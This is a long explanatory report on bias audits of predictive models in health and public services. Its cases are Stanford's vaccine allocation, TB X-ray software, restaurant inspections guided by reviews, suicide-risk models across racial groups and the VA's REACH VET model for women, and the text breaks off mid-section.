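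About 100 Stanford residents and fellows protested on December 18. "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," a Stanford manager told them, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The chief residents rejected that excuse in a letter to Stanford's leaders. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* reported that Stanford apologized the same day as the protest, then dropped the algorithm and gave more doses to front-line residents. One resident told the newspaper that neither residents nor department chairs had taken part in the original decision. This is an unusual case of algorithmic bias because the people who lost out shared a job rather than a race or sex. It is also one of the few cases in which those affected could see the list and get it changed within days.

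### Software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis

Many tuberculosis (TB) programmes have few radiologists, so they can instead use software to score each chest X-ray for signs of the disease and send everyone above a threshold for a sputum test. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, tested five commercial products on X-rays from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who had visited one of three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Nearly all had symptoms. Everyone had a sputum test, whatever their X-ray looked like, so the researchers could count the cases the software missed.

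All five products, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.91, outperformed three experienced local radiologists. But all five were significantly less accurate for people over 60 than for younger people, and for people with a history of TB than for those without. Three products did equally well for men and women, and two did better for men.

The scores of people previously treated for TB suggest what went wrong. The table gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

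| | Treated for TB before | Not treated before |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,586 | 20,341 |
| Sputum test found TB | 17% | 15% |
| Radiologist saw possible or likely TB | 68% | 41% |
| Median score, CAD4TB | 61 | 12 |
| Median score, qXR | 68 | 15 |
| Median score, Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 81 | 15 |
| Median score, JF CXR-1 | 99.6 | 69.5 |
| Median score, InferRead DR | 60 | 24 |

The two groups were about equally likely to have TB, but the software gave previously treated people much higher scores. Qin and colleagues suspect it scores old scars as active disease. To find at least 90% of all cases with CAD4TB, a programme would need a threshold below 50. At that setting the software would flag more than half of the previously treated people, although only 17% of them had TB.

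The radiologists had the same difficulty, so replacing the software with people would not remove the gap. Older age may cause similar confusion. TB was less common in people aged 60 or over than in younger people (12% against 16%), but the radiologists graded a smaller share of the older group's X-rays as normal (18% against 46%).

A false positive here usually means one more sputum test for the patient. The risk is greater where tests are scarce, because a programme that raises its threshold to save tests will miss more people who have TB. If it raised the threshold only for previously treated people, all the extra missed cases would be in that group.

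Qin and colleagues recommended choosing thresholds for each population and urged manufacturers to add basic demographic and clinical data to their products. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest X-ray algorithms for tuberculosis* tested separate thresholds on 3,901 people. They reduced the differences between countries and subgroups, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people with previous TB. A threshold determines how many people in a group the software flags but not how it ranks them, so if scarred lungs score as high as infected ones, any threshold will flag both or miss both.

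New versions have not closed the gap either. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* compared two versions of the software in South Africa and Lesotho. Version 7 was significantly more accurate than version 6, but both did worse for older people and people who had had TB before. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* describes how Médecins Sans Frontières staff in Manila had noticed the same pattern. They also reported that the software missed swollen lymph nodes, a typical sign of TB in children, so a person had to read children's X-rays.

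Since 2021, WHO has advised that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on evidence that WHO rates as low in certainty, and newer guidelines keep it (WHO, 2025). In June 2025, WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation. It still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it requires a confirmatory test before treatment.

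There is a good case for using the software despite its uneven accuracy. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* is a retrospective study of 93,319 people at county and township clinics in Yichang, China. Radiologists had flagged 70 of the 273 people with confirmed TB, while the software flagged 229, including all 70. However, only 1.7% of the people the software flagged had confirmed TB, compared with 10.3% of those the radiologists flagged. If many of those false alarms involve older and previously treated people, as the Dhaka scores suggest, these groups would bear much of the burden of finding the extra cases.

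Subgroup audits are harder in working programmes than they were in Dhaka. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, few people with low X-ray scores have a confirmatory test. A programme can therefore count its false alarms in each group but not the cases it missed.

### Restaurant inspections guided by reviews

City health departments have too few inspectors to visit every restaurant often, and several have tried using customers' reviews to choose which ones to inspect. Slate (2014) reported that New York City officials searched 294,000 Yelp reviews for words such as "sick" and "vomit", and traced food poisoning to three dishes. Boston, Las Vegas and Chicago have also experimented with social media.

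Inspectors guided by customer complaints may follow customers' prejudices. In Food Safety News (2019), Daniel Ho and Kristen Altenburger described matching more than 77,000 New York inspections from 2010 to 2017 with calls to the city's 311 line about food poisoning, and more than 13,000 Seattle-area inspections with 152,000 Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013. Among restaurants with the same inspection score, Asian ones were more likely to attract complaints. An algorithm that treated complaints as evidence of poor hygiene would therefore send inspectors to Asian restaurants more often than their hygiene justified.

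This argument relies on inspection scores measuring hygiene better than complaints do. Ho and Altenburger argue that they do, because customers see the dining room while most of the risk is in the kitchen. People also tend to blame their last meal, although foodborne illness usually takes days to develop. One reviewer expected every restaurant in Chinatown to be dirty.

More recent research suggests that reviews reflect more than prejudice. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) describes Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas's study of millions of Yelp reviews. They found that New York reviews were informative about problems customers can notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but gave little information about less visible ones. So a complaint may reveal something an inspection score misses. That would explain the ethnic gap only if Asian restaurants had more noticeable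 problems than other restaurants with the same score.

Altenburger and Ho, in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, also tested a statistical correction that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The analyst includes the restaurant's ethnicity when fitting the model, so that the other inputs do not absorb its effect. The analyst then averages over ethnicity when scoring restaurants, so that a restaurant's own category does not change its score.

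The correction works poorly when the groups' other inputs barely overlap. If the word "dumpling" appeared almost only in reviews of Asian restaurants, the model would have almost no other restaurants from which to learn what the word predicts, so it would have to extrapolate. Altenburger and Ho found that common machine-learning techniques made this problem worse.

Leaving reviews out might be simpler and reduce accuracy only slightly. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with Boston's inspection department to compare inspectors' own choices with two algorithms. One used only each restaurant's average number of past violations, and the other used a more complex model trained on past inspections and Yelp data. Both did far better than the inspectors, and the second did only slightly better than the first. Even that small gain may be partly due to the more complex model rather than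 the reviews.

Biased targeting can harm diners as well as restaurant owners, because people who eat at a restaurant that inspectors reach late are exposed to any hazard for longer. Chicago's health department used a predictive model to schedule inspections so that it would find critical violations sooner. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) assessed whether the model was fair to the people the restaurants served, based on the average time to find a critical violation, and found that it treated inspections unequally.

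Ho and Altenburger called on health departments to check for such bias, and on review sites to ask customers about their symptoms, when they fell ill and what else they had eaten. They studied complaints that an algorithm would use, so their evidence does not show how many inspections any city misdirected.

### COVID-19 severity and blood oxygen

Hospitals also had to judge which COVID-19 patients were likely to deteriorate. In their Boston study of models built for this purpose, Estiri and colleagues (2022) found a gap by age rather than race.

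A severity model can pass one test for bias and fail another. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine teams' models for scoring COVID-19 severity from chest X-rays, using images from 814 patients. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with radiologists equally well across sex, age, race and ethnicity groups. They also checked whether the model's ability to separate moderate or severe disease from milder disease differed by more than ten percentage points between groups. The winning model was the only one with no significant gap in agreement. The runner-up failed that check but had no gaps on the second. The models were competition entries, so these results do not show that any patient received worse care.

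A model can also inherit an error from a medical device. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) attributes this error to calibration on too narrow a range of people. It says the error may have delayed the recognition of dangerously low oxygen, and therefore critical care, during the pandemic, but does not estimate how many patients were harmed.

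If a hospital gives oxygen to patients whose blood-oxygen reading is below 92%, a patient with a true level of 90% and a reading of 93% would not get it. A severity model that used the reading would also rank this patient too low. If the model's label was whether patients received oxygen, the low ranking would appear correct because this patient received none. An audit could find the error only by comparing the readings with direct measurements of blood oxygen.

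Barbosa da Silva and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in Latin America and the Caribbean, where hospitals import most devices without calibrating them locally. They recommend that health authorities validate imported tools on local patients and require developers to report performance for each subgroup.

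## Do suicide-risk models find Black and Native American patients?

US health systems including the Veterans Health Administration, HealthPartners and several Kaiser Permanente regions use models that estimate patients' suicide risk from their medical records (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models*, 2021). A high score usually prompts a clinician to assess the patient further, so patients whom the model misses may lose a chance of help. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues point out in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023) that false alarms can also do harm, for instance if they lead to a "wellness" check by police.

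In the largest audit, models that predict suicide deaths did badly for Black and Native American patients, although the audit included very few suicide deaths among them. Models that predict suicide attempts have mostly ranked patients by risk about equally well in every racial group.

### How a thin record lowers a score

The best-studied models come from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a group of researchers in US health systems. The models score each visit, so a patient's score can change from one appointment to the next. The inputs include age, diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts, hospital stays and answers to the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with one question about suicidal thoughts.

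Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each input a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) lists the largest weights in an MHRN model that predicts suicide attempts after primary care visits. In that model, a depression diagnosis in the past five years adds 1.72 and a suicide attempt in the same period adds 1.67. If a patient has both, the model subtracts 1.00, for a total of 2.39. The weights are on a logarithmic scale, so the model puts this patient's odds of an attempt at about 11 times those of someone with neither entry but an otherwise identical record.

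The second patient might be just as depressed and have also attempted suicide, but never have seen a doctor about it. The model counts a missing diagnosis the same as good health, so it rates this patient as low risk.

Black patients seem more likely to have such gaps. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* (Rockett, Wang and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of adults in Tennessee's Medicaid programme who died by suicide or possible suicide. In the year before death, 51% of the White adults had used prescribed antidepressants, compared with 29% of the Black adults. Black patients may have received more treatment without drugs, but a model that relies on prescriptions would still score them lower.

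*Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk estimation* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025) tested several types of model on Maryland records that included 1,944 people who died by suicide. It found no bias by age, sex or race. But the models were better at identifying suicides among patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, by 2 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the data. Thin records may therefore matter more than race itself, though race affects whose records are thin.

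### Suicide deaths in seven health systems

In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues published an audit of models that predict suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They used 13,980,570 visits by 1,433,543 patients aged 13 or older at seven health systems between 2009 and 2017. Within 90 days of a visit, 768 patients died by suicide. Many had made several visits in the 90 days before they died, so 3,143 visits were followed by a suicide in that window.

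The researchers trained two models, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. A random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions between inputs. Both models included race and ethnicity. The table shows visit counts and suicide rates for the whole dataset, and AUCs for the test half. Most of the AUCs come from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

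| Race or ethnicity | Visits that preceded a suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |

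At the 90th percentile of risk, the logistic model's sensitivity was 62.2% for White patients, 27.5% for those with no recorded race and 10.0% for Black patients. The random forest's figures were 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%. When flagging only the riskiest 5% of visits, one model identified nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% of those among Black and Native American patients. MDedge reports the other model's sensitivity as 41% for White patients, 7% for Native American patients and 3% for Black patients.

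The models seem to have failed Black and Native American patients in different ways. The logistic model ranked Black patients' visits fairly well against each other (AUC 0.775), but few of their visits that preceded a suicide scored in the riskiest 5% of all visits. One likely reason is that Black patients' recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of White patients', and a model that includes race can learn to lower their scores accordingly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients also had a low rate and the models had high sensitivity for them. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would identify more of those at risk. Lowering it for Native American patients would help much less, because the model ranked their visits little better than chance (AUC 0.599).

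These results are based on very few patients. Black patients made 65 visits that preceded a suicide and Native American patients made 21, but only about half of these visits were in the test data. The published sensitivities for Black patients are consistent with 30 such visits, with the logistic model flagging three and the random forest two. Patients who died averaged about four visits each, so the 65 visits may represent only about 16 people and the 21 visits about five.

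The 95% confidence interval for the logistic model's sensitivity was 0% to 23% for Black patients and 59% to 65% for White patients. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the gap's true size is very uncertain. For Native American patients, the AUC's interval ran from 0.51 to 0.69, and two or three people may have largely determined the result. Gregory Simon, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the team could not tell whether the cause was too small a sample, biased care or differences in how people use care.

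The finding for patients with no recorded race is more reliable because 313 of their visits preceded a suicide. These patients had the highest suicide rate, more than twice that of White patients, yet the logistic model missed nearly three-quarters of those visits at the 90th-percentile cutoff. Walter Wilson, who chaired an American Psychiatric Association council on minority mental health, asked whether these patients distrusted health care or had too few appointments for anyone to record their race. If they had too few appointments, their records could also lack signs of suicide risk.

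### Suicide attempts

Kaiser's clinics use different models from the ones Coley and colleagues audited. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute says that these models predict self-harm or suicide attempts, and that an audit of the one used in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance.

Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so models that predict them are easier to train and test. Shortreed and colleagues studied nearly the same mental health visits as Coley and colleagues and found that 0.65% were followed by an attempt within 90 days, and 0.023% by a suicide death. Among patients whose race or ethnicity was known, their simplest model for attempts had an AUC between 0.830 and 0.861 in every group. They had too few deaths among Black, Native American and Pacific Islander patients to calculate confidence intervals for the models that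 predicted death.

A model can have a similar AUC across racial groups but differ in sensitivity. Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, tested an existing logistic model on 1,408,682 mental health visits by 254,777 Kaiser patients in Northern California. The AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups, according to Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023). But at a threshold that left 95% of non-cases unflagged, sensitivity ranged from 28% for Native American patients to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The model therefore missed the largest share of cases among Native American patients, who also had the highest attempt rate, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall.

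Other studies of attempts have found small or inconsistent racial gaps. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports an AUC of 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for White adolescents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study included 200 Black adolescents who had attempted suicide, far more than most audits include. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* examined models at the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham. Among 1.2 million general outpatients, AUC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. The researchers found limited evidence of disparities by race alone.

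### Two models at an Indian Health Service unit

Haroz and colleagues tested published models on a mostly Native American population, working with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and a southwestern US unit of the Indian Health Service (IHS), the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans. Their data covered 16,835 adults from 2017 to 2021, of whom 324 attempted suicide and 37 died by suicide. After they removed visits where nobody could have assessed suicide risk, such as vaccine appointments, about 331,600 visits by 13,761 patients remained. Of these patients, 94% were Native American.

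They compared MHRN's primary care models and a model from Vanderbilt University with the unit's existing screening. They counted a patient as identified by screening if the patient had a positive questionnaire or a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts in the previous 90 days, or any earlier recorded suicide attempt.

| | MHRN | Vanderbilt | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attempt within 90 days | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
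| AUC, suicide death within 90 days | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Visits flagged for each one that preceded an attempt, at screening's sensitivity (37%) | 50 | 172 | 39 |
| The same, at 70% sensitivity | 123 | 216 | Not possible |

The researchers had expected both models to do worse than in their original settings, but MHRN's did well. It had a higher AUC than screening, but at the sensitivity that screening achieved, staff would have to assess 50 flagged visits to find one that preceded an attempt, compared with 39 for screening, and the confidence intervals overlap. The model is more useful because, unlike with screening, staff can lower its threshold to find more patients, though this also produces more false alarms. Screening identified none of the patients who died.

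Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because of its 713 inputs, many of which were counts of billing and treatment codes that can vary with local practice. Body mass index was the third most important input in Vanderbilt's data but ranked 810th at the IHS unit, and prescriptions for a common type of antidepressant fell from 7th to 825th. MHRN's researchers had chosen fewer inputs, based on known risk factors, and a depression diagnosis was the most important in both places. Neither model's probabilities were accurate at the IHS unit until they were recalibrated to local data.

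Several differences could explain why these results look so much better than those of Coley and colleagues. Haroz and colleagues tested predictions of suicide attempts as well as deaths, which gave them many more cases among Native American patients. Patients received clinic care, emergency care and many of their prescriptions from one health service, which may have left fewer gaps in their records. The tribe's own surveillance system also supplied the data on deaths. MHRN's model for deaths did well too, but its AUC of 0.86 is nearly as uncertain as the 0.599 in the earlier audit, because only 18 of the 36 deaths with enough earlier data followed a suitable visit within 90 days.

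The MHRN approach has also worked for Alaska Native and American Indian patients in Alaska. Shaw and colleagues tested it on 47,413 of their primary care visits in 2022 and found an AUC of 0.826. The 5% of visits scored as riskiest included 40% of those that preceded a suicide attempt.

Even an accurate model can't flag someone who doesn't come in. At the IHS unit, 108 of 388 suicide attempts and half of the deaths occurred without a suitable visit in the previous 90 days.

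A high attempt rate among flagged patients does not necessarily mean that a model works well for their group. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* tested the Vanderbilt model in its home medical centre. To find one patient who would attempt suicide, staff would have to screen 176 Black patients in the highest-risk group, compared with 373 White patients. The higher attempt rate among these Black patients could mean that the model predicts better for them, or that they had to be at greater risk than White patients to get the same score.

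### Thirteen Black patients in Massachusetts

MHRN's models did worse in a mostly White population than at the IHS unit. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied them to 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health, 84.5% of them by White patients. The AUC for attempts within 90 days was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialty mental health care. A health system's racial make-up is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will work there. The researchers point to differences in coding and clinical practice as well as in patients.

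Models trained on UMass data did much better, with AUCs of up to 0.98 for mental health visits. These figures may be too high because the researchers split the data by visit rather than by patient. The same person could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and a model could do well partly by matching that person's records.

Josselyn and colleagues also report that sensitivity was zero for Black patients in some of their tests, which they describe as unfair treatment. But the test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt in the primary care group and twelve in the mental health care group. Sensitivity based on one person can only be 0% or 100%, and with twelve people, each one changes it by about eight percentage points. The result gives a hospital good reason not to rely on these models for Black patients, but it doesn't establish that the models work worse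 for Black patients than for other patients.

Pooling results from many hospitals would help. *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not* (Xiao, Walsh and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) proposes a shared framework for evaluating suicide-risk models. Xiao, Walsh and colleagues say the models are advancing faster than health systems' means of assessing them.

### Suicides recorded as something else

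Some suicides among Black patients may have gone unrecorded, and having more cases would not fix that problem with the label. In the data from Shortreed and colleagues, Black patients' rate of suicide attempts after mental health visits was about three-quarters of White patients' (0.52% against 0.71%). In nearly the same set of visits, Coley and colleagues found that Black patients' rate of recorded suicide deaths was only about a fifth of White patients'. Unrecorded suicides could explain part of this difference, but Black patients may also have survived attempts more often, for example because they used different methods.

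A medical examiner or coroner needs evidence of intent, such as a note or a psychiatric history, to rule a death a suicide. Rockett and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that 31% of White people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people. Without evidence of intent, the official may record an injury of undetermined intent.

The researchers studied 105,946 deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials recorded as either suicide or undetermined. Black people had 33 undetermined deaths for every 100 recorded suicides, and White people had 14. After adjustment for age, sex, education, psychiatric history and method of injury, the odds that a death was recorded as undetermined rather than suicide were 2.38 times as high for Black people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people, as for White people. The study excluded Native Americans, partly because their numbers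 were small.

These are odds of *potential* misclassification, since nobody knows how many of the undetermined deaths were suicides. Rockett and colleagues suggest that poor data might explain much of the gap between Black and White suicide rates, but undetermined deaths alone could not. The official rates were 5.3 per 100,000 for Black people and 13.5 for White people. If every undetermined death had been a suicide, the rates would have been about 7.0 and 15.3, raising the Black rate from 39% to 46% of the White rate. A larger effect would require many suicides to have been recorded in other categories, such as accidental poisoning. Shortreed and colleagues cite more recent work that found low rates of misclassification.

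Even modest misclassification can distort an audit if it affects the same people the model misses. Rockett and colleagues found that people with no psychiatric condition on their death certificate had about three times the odds of having their death ruled undetermined. Many of them probably also had sparse medical records and so would have received low risk scores.

Suppose that 100 people in one group die by suicide, 50 with a recorded psychiatric history and 50 without. A model flags 30 of those with a history and 5 of those without, so its true sensitivity is 35%. Officials record a suicide for only 40 of the people with a history and 20 of those without. If the model flagged the same proportion of recorded suicides in each subgroup, an audit would find 26 of 60 flagged and report a sensitivity of 43%. The audit would treat the unrecorded suicides as non-cases, so the low scores the model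 gave most of them would count as correct.

Every audit of a suicide-risk model, including those that found no racial gap, can measure only how well the model finds recorded suicides or attempts. If officials miss more suicides among Black people with sparse records, the true gap in sensitivity could be larger than the published one. Audits of attempts have a similar problem, because an attempt enters the data only if the patient reaches care and a clinician codes the injury as self-harm.

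Auditors could count undetermined deaths as suicides and see whether the results change, but this would include some deaths that were not suicides and miss suicides recorded as accidents. Classifying deaths more accurately would address the problem more directly. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of written accounts of deaths from 37 states. Using race-specific accounts to build the model significantly improved its ability to identify suicides among Black people.

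## Did the suicide-risk model used for US veterans overlook women?

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET to choose patients for suicide-prevention outreach. In 2024, reporters showed that its inputs included risks specific to men and left out two that affect far more women than men. Their finding does not show whether the model missed a larger share of women than men among patients who attempted or died by suicide, and none of the main evaluations gives its error rates by sex.

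### From health record to outreach

VA's health service, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), runs the model every month on the records of everyone it has treated in the past two years. The model is a logistic regression that uses 61 inputs to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. Each facility then flags the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores. At seven facilities that congressional auditors examined for GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the number of patients flagged in June 2021 ranged from 16 to 46.

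A coordinator at the facility finds a suitable clinician for each flagged patient. The clinician checks the patient's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and contacts the patient to offer more help. Patients the model doesn't flag still get VHA's ordinary suicide screening at least once a year.

An earlier version of the model had 381 inputs. Patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, but the model was too large to run easily. VHA therefore worked with Harvard researchers to find a smaller set of inputs that predicted about as well.

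### Risks in men's lives and women's

In May 2024, the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation of the model's 61 inputs. The Markup also published it, under the title *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. Two of the inputs were "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", with no equivalent for any group of women. The model also used race. A VA official told the reporters that being a man, especially a White man, predicted suicide better than clinical factors known to affect women.

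The model's inputs did not include military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, although both raise the risk of suicide among women veterans. When VA asks patients whether anyone forced them into sexual activity during their service, about one in three women and one in 50 men answer yes. The model also left out pregnancy, menopause, gun ownership and whether a veteran was gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. VA researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

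The investigation came soon after VA data showed that the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, four times the increase among men. The rate itself was still higher among men.

GAO's list of the model's inputs also includes sex and marital status separately, so divorce may have changed a woman's score too. The list gives no weights, so it can't show how far apart a divorced man and an otherwise identical divorced woman would score.

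### Would the missing factors have helped?

Matthew Miller, VA's executive director for suicide prevention, told the reporters that the department had considered military sexual trauma among hundreds of variables but left it out because others predicted suicide more strongly. That may well be true, but a factor that is a weak predictor for patients as a whole can still be a strong one for women.

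Suppose 1,000 patients die by suicide, 50 of them women, and a new input lets a model flag five more of those women. Sensitivity for women rises by ten percentage points, but overall sensitivity rises by only half a percentage point. The list has a fixed number of places, so each woman added displaces someone else, and if any of those displaced die by suicide, the overall gain is smaller. A developer who judged inputs by overall accuracy could reasonably drop this input.

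VHA chose its inputs in much this way. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, describes how VHA's analysts first worked out how many inputs to keep and then used elastic net to select them. Elastic net penalizes every weight in a model, so an input stays in the model only if it improves the fit across all the training data by enough to outweigh its penalty. VHA has warned that variables outside the model, such as bipolar II disorder, may still predict suicide. In reporting the audit by Coley and colleagues, Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute described the general problem that methods that maximize performance across a whole population tend to work best for its largest group.

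A better argument for the department is that the model may have picked up much of the same risk indirectly. If a woman became depressed, took antidepressants or attempted suicide after an assault, those entries could already count towards her score. Including the assault as well would help only if it improved the prediction beyond those entries. It would matter most for a woman who had told a clinician about the assault but had no diagnosis or treatment on record. Researchers could test this by training the model with and without the two factors and comparing its sensitivity among women, with the same number of patients flagged each time, but Miller cited no such comparison.

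### The missing error rates

The reporters asked VA for data on the patients the model had flagged. VA keeps a monthly dashboard of these patients and their outcomes, but said it would release the information only in response to a freedom-of-information request. VHA had told GAO in April 2022 that it was studying how the model performed by age, sex and race, but had not set a publication date.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, had already reported that 40,816 patients entered the top 0.1% of predicted suicide risk between March 2017 and December 2018, and that 7.0% of them were women. Women probably made up a larger share of all patients, since more than 800,000 women were using VA services by 2024. But if women died by suicide less often than men, an accurate model would flag proportionately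 fewer of them. The 7.0% should therefore be compared with women's share of suicides among VHA patients. If that share was well above 7%, the model flagged too few women.

Models elsewhere show that suicide is not inherently harder to predict in women. In a Danish study described in *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention*, the AUC was 0.88 for women and 0.80 for men. *Explainable artificial intelligence models for predicting risk of suicide* tested four types of model in Quebec, fitting each separately to men and women. After the researchers rebalanced the training data to give suicides more influence, sensitivity was 40% to 47% for women and 31% to 38% for men. Without rebalancing, it was below 10% for both sexes.

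These results may not apply to REACH VET. The women in Quebec had a separate model, whereas women at a VHA facility compete with men for places on one list, so a high AUC among women would not guarantee that the model flags many of them. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* reports good calibration by sex and race for a different, experimental model, but good calibration does not show whether the model would find the same share of at-risk women as at-risk men.

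### Why the model misses 98% of suicides

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, reconstructed the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked who attempted or died by suicide in the 30 days after each run. They did this for all patients and for veterans with legal involvement, meaning those who had used VA programmes for people in jail, in court or leaving prison. The table shows monthly averages.

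| | All patients | Veterans with legal involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 6,277,109 | 49,101 |
| Patients flagged | 6,276 (0.1%) | 739 (1.5%) |
| Suicide deaths | 179 | 3.4 |
| Suicide deaths among flagged patients | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| False negative rate, deaths | 98.1% | 82.4% |
| False negative rate, attempts and deaths | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| PPV, attempts and deaths | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The model's false negative rate of 98.1% mostly reflects how few patients VHA flags. Sensitivity equals the share of patients flagged multiplied by the ratio of their suicide rate to the average. VHA flagged 0.1% of patients, and they died by suicide at about 19 times the average rate, which gives a sensitivity of 1.9%. To find half of all suicides while flagging the same number of patients, the model would have to identify a group whose suicide rate was 500 times the average.

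Flagging more patients would identify more of those who die by suicide, but it would also require many more reviews. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) compared algorithms for VHA. With the most sensitive one, 10.7% of suicides were among the 1% of patients ranked at highest risk, and 28.1% were among the top 5%. VHA deployed a different algorithm with fairly similar sensitivity. In 2018, flagging 5% of patients would have meant reviewing about 314,000 a month instead of 6,276.

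Men were most of the patients who died, so the model missed about 98% of suicides among men too. Even if it had identified none of the women who died by suicide, its sensitivity would have been only about two percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap could have been larger for attempts and deaths combined, because the model found 14.5% of those cases.

The small numbers also make sensitivity for women hard to measure. About 17 flagged patients died by suicide across the five months. Women made up 7% of newly flagged patients, and if they made up the same share of these deaths, about one of the 17 was a woman. VHA would need to pool many years of deaths or measure attempts instead.

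### Leaving out a group's risk factor

Veterans with legal involvement offer a partial test of the department's defence, because the model had no input for arrest or imprisonment either. It still flagged them at about 15 times the rate for all patients. Its inputs did include homelessness, substance use and earlier suicide attempts, which probably captured much of the same risk.

The model missed a smaller share of suicides in this group than among other patients, although the estimate that it missed 82.4% is very uncertain. The monthly averages imply about 17 deaths in this group over the five months, of which the model flagged about three, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 97%. The gap for attempts and deaths combined is much more reliable because it is based on about 178 cases a month.

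In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (2025), the same researchers, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, tried to improve the model for veterans with legal involvement. They used records from 2021 to train new versions that predicted suicide attempts and deaths together. A version trained on all patients missed 55.1% of cases among veterans with legal involvement. One trained only on those veterans missed 52.7%, which would mean finding about four more people each month. The difference was not statistically significant.

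Adding an input for which veterans had legal involvement did not change the model's predictions. Meerwijk and colleagues also added four factors that clinicians had suggested for this group: family discord, severe pain, a positive result on a suicide questionnaire, and past attempts that caused injury. The false negative rate was then 53.6%, slightly higher than without them. All of these rates are probably too low, because the researchers tested each version on the data they had used to train it.

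So a model can leave out a group's most obvious risk factor and still predict almost as well, as the department argued. But this study tested neither military sexual trauma nor partner violence, and the group it examined, unlike women, was already heavily over-represented among flagged patients.

### Fewer attempts, but no measurable change in deaths

The value of being on the list depends on what the outreach achieves. Patients tend to be flagged when they are doing badly, and many would improve anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's benefit. McCarthy and colleagues instead compared the change among flagged patients with the change among those just below the cutoff, then subtracted the corresponding difference for 2014–2015, before the programme existed.

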